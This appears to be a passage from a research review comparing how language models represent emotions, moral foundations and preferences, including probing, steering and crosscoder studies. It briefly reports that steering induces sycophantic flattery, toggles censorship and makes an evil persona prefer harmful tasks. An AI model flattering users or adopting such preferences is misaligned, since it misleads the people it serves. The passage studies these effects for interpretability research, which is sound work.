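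Scherbakov and colleagues tested this by replacing the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concepts with neutral nouns such as "thing". Eight of the ten vectors barely changed, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 to the originals. This suggests that most of the vectors don't depend on a handful of words, but they could still depend on the hundreds of less distinctive words that remain. Repeating the comparison with untrained versions of the three models would be a better control.

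The gap between dispositions and procedures is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The vectors for procedural concepts are also among those that change most within a single model when the researchers put the same stories into a different prompt format, while the vectors for comforting or physical violence hardly change. The procedural vectors may therefore match less well across models because they are less stable, not because the models represent procedures differently. The researchers chose all the concepts for their relevance to AI safety, so the study has no perceptual set to compare with the moral one.

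### Emotions across model families

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) gave 12 models short passages about people feeling one of 21 emotions, then calculated a vector for each emotion and the similarity between each pair of vectors. For pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM2 and Mistral families, the rank correlation between their similarities ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, and was highest for two generations of Llama.

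Jeong calls these arrangements nearly identical, which is too strong for the lower end of the range. Suppose there are ten pleasant and ten unpleasant emotions, and two models agree only that any two emotions of the same kind are more alike than any two of different kinds. If each model otherwise ranks the pairs at random, the rank correlation will still be about 0.75. The models would have to agree about finer distinctions to reach 0.92, but not to reach 0.74.

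Pleasantness seems to be the most widely shared part of these maps. In six Gemma 2 models, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that the main direction of variation correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.71 to 0.78. The match with ratings of arousal (how calm or agitated an emotion is) was weaker and varied more between models. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for emotion vectors derived from images.

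Jeong's study also includes two models that represent emotions similarly but behave differently. The emotion maps of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B had a correlation of 0.81. On a separate test of temperament, however, Qwen gave way easily on matters of fact but followed procedures inconsistently, while Llama did the reverse. This fits the distinction between representing and preferring, although giving way on a fact may have little to do with emotions.

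The method of extracting the vectors can matter more than the model. Jeong compared emotion vectors from the prepared passages with vectors from text the model generated itself. The correlation between the two maps was 0.09 within Mistral 7B and 0.36 within Llama 3.1 8B. Maps from two different models that processed the same passages were far more similar than maps from one model using the two methods. Some of the apparent convergence between model families presumably comes from the shared passages.

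### Moral foundations inside models

Research on moral concepts mostly uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into pairs of opposites such as care and harm, or authority and subversion. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trained a probe for each of six foundations in two models with different architectures. OLMo 2 1B is a standard transformer, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts transformer that uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token. The models have the same developer, tokenizer and number of layers, but their training texts are comparable rather than identical.

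In both models, the directions for the six foundations were distinct but somewhat aligned. Their average cosine was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. A fair test of convergence needs this kind of control, but the study uses it to show that moral concepts have something in common within a model. It does not show whether moral concepts are more similar across the two models than other concepts are. Similar averages are also weak evidence that two models arrange the foundations similarly. If the cosines between three foundations are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10 in one model, and 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 in another, both models average 0.25, but a different pair of foundations is closest in each.

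The same study trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because the approved route would take hours. The direction for a dilemma between care and authority lay partly in the plane spanned by the separate care and authority directions, about 2.7 times as much as in the plane of a mismatched pair. The models therefore represent which concerns are in conflict, but two models could do this equally well and still disagree about what the nurse should have done.

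Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, compared 23 models with human judgments of everyday actions. They subtracted the average activation over all actions from each action's activation, then averaged the results for the actions people rated most typical of each moral category. They then calculated the cosine between each category and its opposite. A negative cosine means the two lie on opposite sides of the overall average in the model's activations.

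| Opposites | Average cosine | Standard deviation | Models with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 0.26 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 0.38 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 0.43 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 0.28 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0.15 | 0 of 23 |

Li and colleagues conclude that most models fail to separate care from harm and authority from subversion. But opposites can overlap because they share a subject. Comforting a crying child and hitting one are both about a vulnerable child, and obeying and defying a police officer are both about the police. Suppose a model represents care as (t, v) and harm as (t, −v), where t is the shared subject and v is the moral difference. The cosine is

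(t² − v²) / (t² + v²).

With v = 1, this is 0.38 if t is 1.5 and −0.60 if t is 0.5. A linear probe could separate care from harm perfectly in both cases. Scherbakov and colleagues used matched stories, which cancel the shared subject. This may be why opposites such as comforting and tormenting gave stable vectors in their study.

A shared subject cannot explain everything, because linear probes recovered the human ratings poorly too. At best, they explained 34% of the variation, for the care and harm foundation in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, since each rating came from a single person.

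Li and colleagues' results offer indirect evidence about convergence, since they did not compare the models directly. In nearly all the models, authority and subversion overlap, so the models depart from human judgments in the same way. The models differ much more on fairness and cheating, where the cosines spread almost three times as widely as those for sanctity and degradation. Models may therefore converge on some moral concepts and not on others, and averaging across the concepts would hide this difference.

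### How tuning changes moral representations

Li and colleagues also tuned four models with DPO on about 251,000 human moral judgments. The models' accuracy on new judgments rose to between 69% and 78%, but the arrangement of their representations of moral concepts hardly changed, and its correlation with the human arrangement stayed at around 0.05. Another method, which trained the representations directly, raised the correlation to between 0.24 and 0.28 but improved the judgments only modestly.

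Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found larger effects of tuning, which differed between families. They studied 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, seven only pretrained and seven instruction-tuned. For each moral foundation, they calculated a vector from short scenarios and used it to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. All seven pretrained models separated all five foundations from a baseline of ordinary social norms, so the distinctions do not depend on instruction tuning. The separation could be slight, however, because it counted if moral posts outscored the baseline only a little more than 55% of the time.

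Instruction tuning then strengthened the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. It also made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to steering along the moral vectors, but more than tripled the response of Llama 3.1 8B. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because tuning can move two groups of texts further apart without changing which groups are neighbours.

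The families also differ in where moral features are strongest. In two Llama models with 32 layers, features from sparse autoencoders aligned best with the moral vectors around layers 15 to 19. In Qwen2.5 7B, alignment was highest in the early and late layers, and in Qwen3 30B it peaked in the final ones. Different groups trained the autoencoders with different settings, which could account for some of this difference. If the difference is real, comparing two families at the same relative depth would make their moral representations look less alike than they are.

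### Features that only one model has

Researchers who choose in advance which concepts to compare will miss any concept that only one model has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) searches for such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so one dictionary of features describes both. The paper reserves a small part of the dictionary for features that help reconstruct only one of the models.

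Qwen had an exclusive feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering along it switched censorship and pro-government answers on and off. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model assert American superiority. In contrast, the researchers translated a direction for sycophancy from Llama into Qwen through the shared features, and it produced similar flattery in both models.

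These differences are plausible, since the two developers used different data and work under different laws. But the method reserves space for exclusive features however similar the models are, and in tests on artificial data it produced more false positives than a standard crosscoder. The researchers partly addressed this by using a separate linear map to translate exclusive features into the other model, where many had no similar effect. The study shows that models can differ on values, but it does not report whether features about values are exclusive more often than features about other subjects, such as chemistry or cooking.

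### The balance of the indirect evidence

Moderate evidence supports the view that language models share basic evaluative concepts about as well as factual ones. In the only side-by-side comparison, emotions matched across models at least as well as most other topics. Three model families agree so closely on 1,036 concepts that the agreement is unlikely to come from wording alone, although nobody has measured how much wording contributes.

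The evidence for weaker convergence is narrower, and concerns contested subjects such as national politics, the spread of results for fairness, and the different effects of tuning in different model families. A more general reason for caution is that features with complex meanings matched less well between Mamba and Pythia than features for single words. If fairness is a more complex concept than redness, its representation may converge less for that reason, whether or not it is a value.

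These studies don't isolate the effect of architecture, because they compare transformers with other transformers, and the comparisons between families also vary the training text. The two Pythia models were trained on the same collection of text, but they share a design.

### How models represent approval

A model could also represent how good an option is by its own standards, which is closer to a preference than a concept such as cruelty is. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) looked for such a representation by asking models whether they supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." Its candidate was the direction along which the activations varied most. In Qwen2.5 14B, a statement's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decision.

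The direction was not specific to values, since statements about alphabetical order fell along it almost exactly as they did along a direction that separates true from false. Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis because it combines what the model treats as good with what it accepts as true. Steering along it changed both the models' answers and their reasoning. For example, a steered model defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by asserting that "i" comes before "h".

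Lu and colleagues found an axis of this kind in eight instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and describe it as a convergent solution. The models all have such an axis, but they can differ in where they place a given statement on it. Lu and colleagues found the axis separately in each model and oriented it so that the statements that model supports lie at the positive end. If one model supports legal abortion and another opposes it, both can have a perfect valence-assent axis with the same statement at opposite ends. In smaller models, the axis followed the model's own answers more closely than it followed the truth, so it seems to reflect what each model accepts. Correlating the positions of the 175 statements between models would show whether they also accept the same things.

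Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to a model's choices between outcomes, then trained probes to predict those utilities from the model's activations. The probes were more accurate in larger models. Because each probe was trained on one model's choices, accurate probes in two models show that both represent their own preferences, but not that those preferences agree.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested such probes more thoroughly. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a probe for each model. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Both probes did better than a probe trained on a separate model's representation of the task's text, so they probably use more than the subject of the task.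 In Gemma, the researchers also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they raised the strength of this change from strongly negative to strongly positive, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%.

Gilg and colleagues did not compare the two models' directions or rankings with each other, but they did compare Gemma's default assistant with other personas they instructed it to adopt. The preferences of one, an evil persona, had a slightly negative correlation (−0.15) with the assistant's. The probe trained on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.24. The probe's scores were higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones when the model acted as the assistant, and the reverse when it acted as the evil persona.

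A correlation of 0.24 is weak, so the personas share only part of the representation. But steering along the assistant's direction raised the chance that six other personas picked the favoured task from about 5% to 95%. One network can therefore use largely the same direction to choose kindness in one role and cruelty in another. Two networks that shared such a direction could likewise have different preferences.
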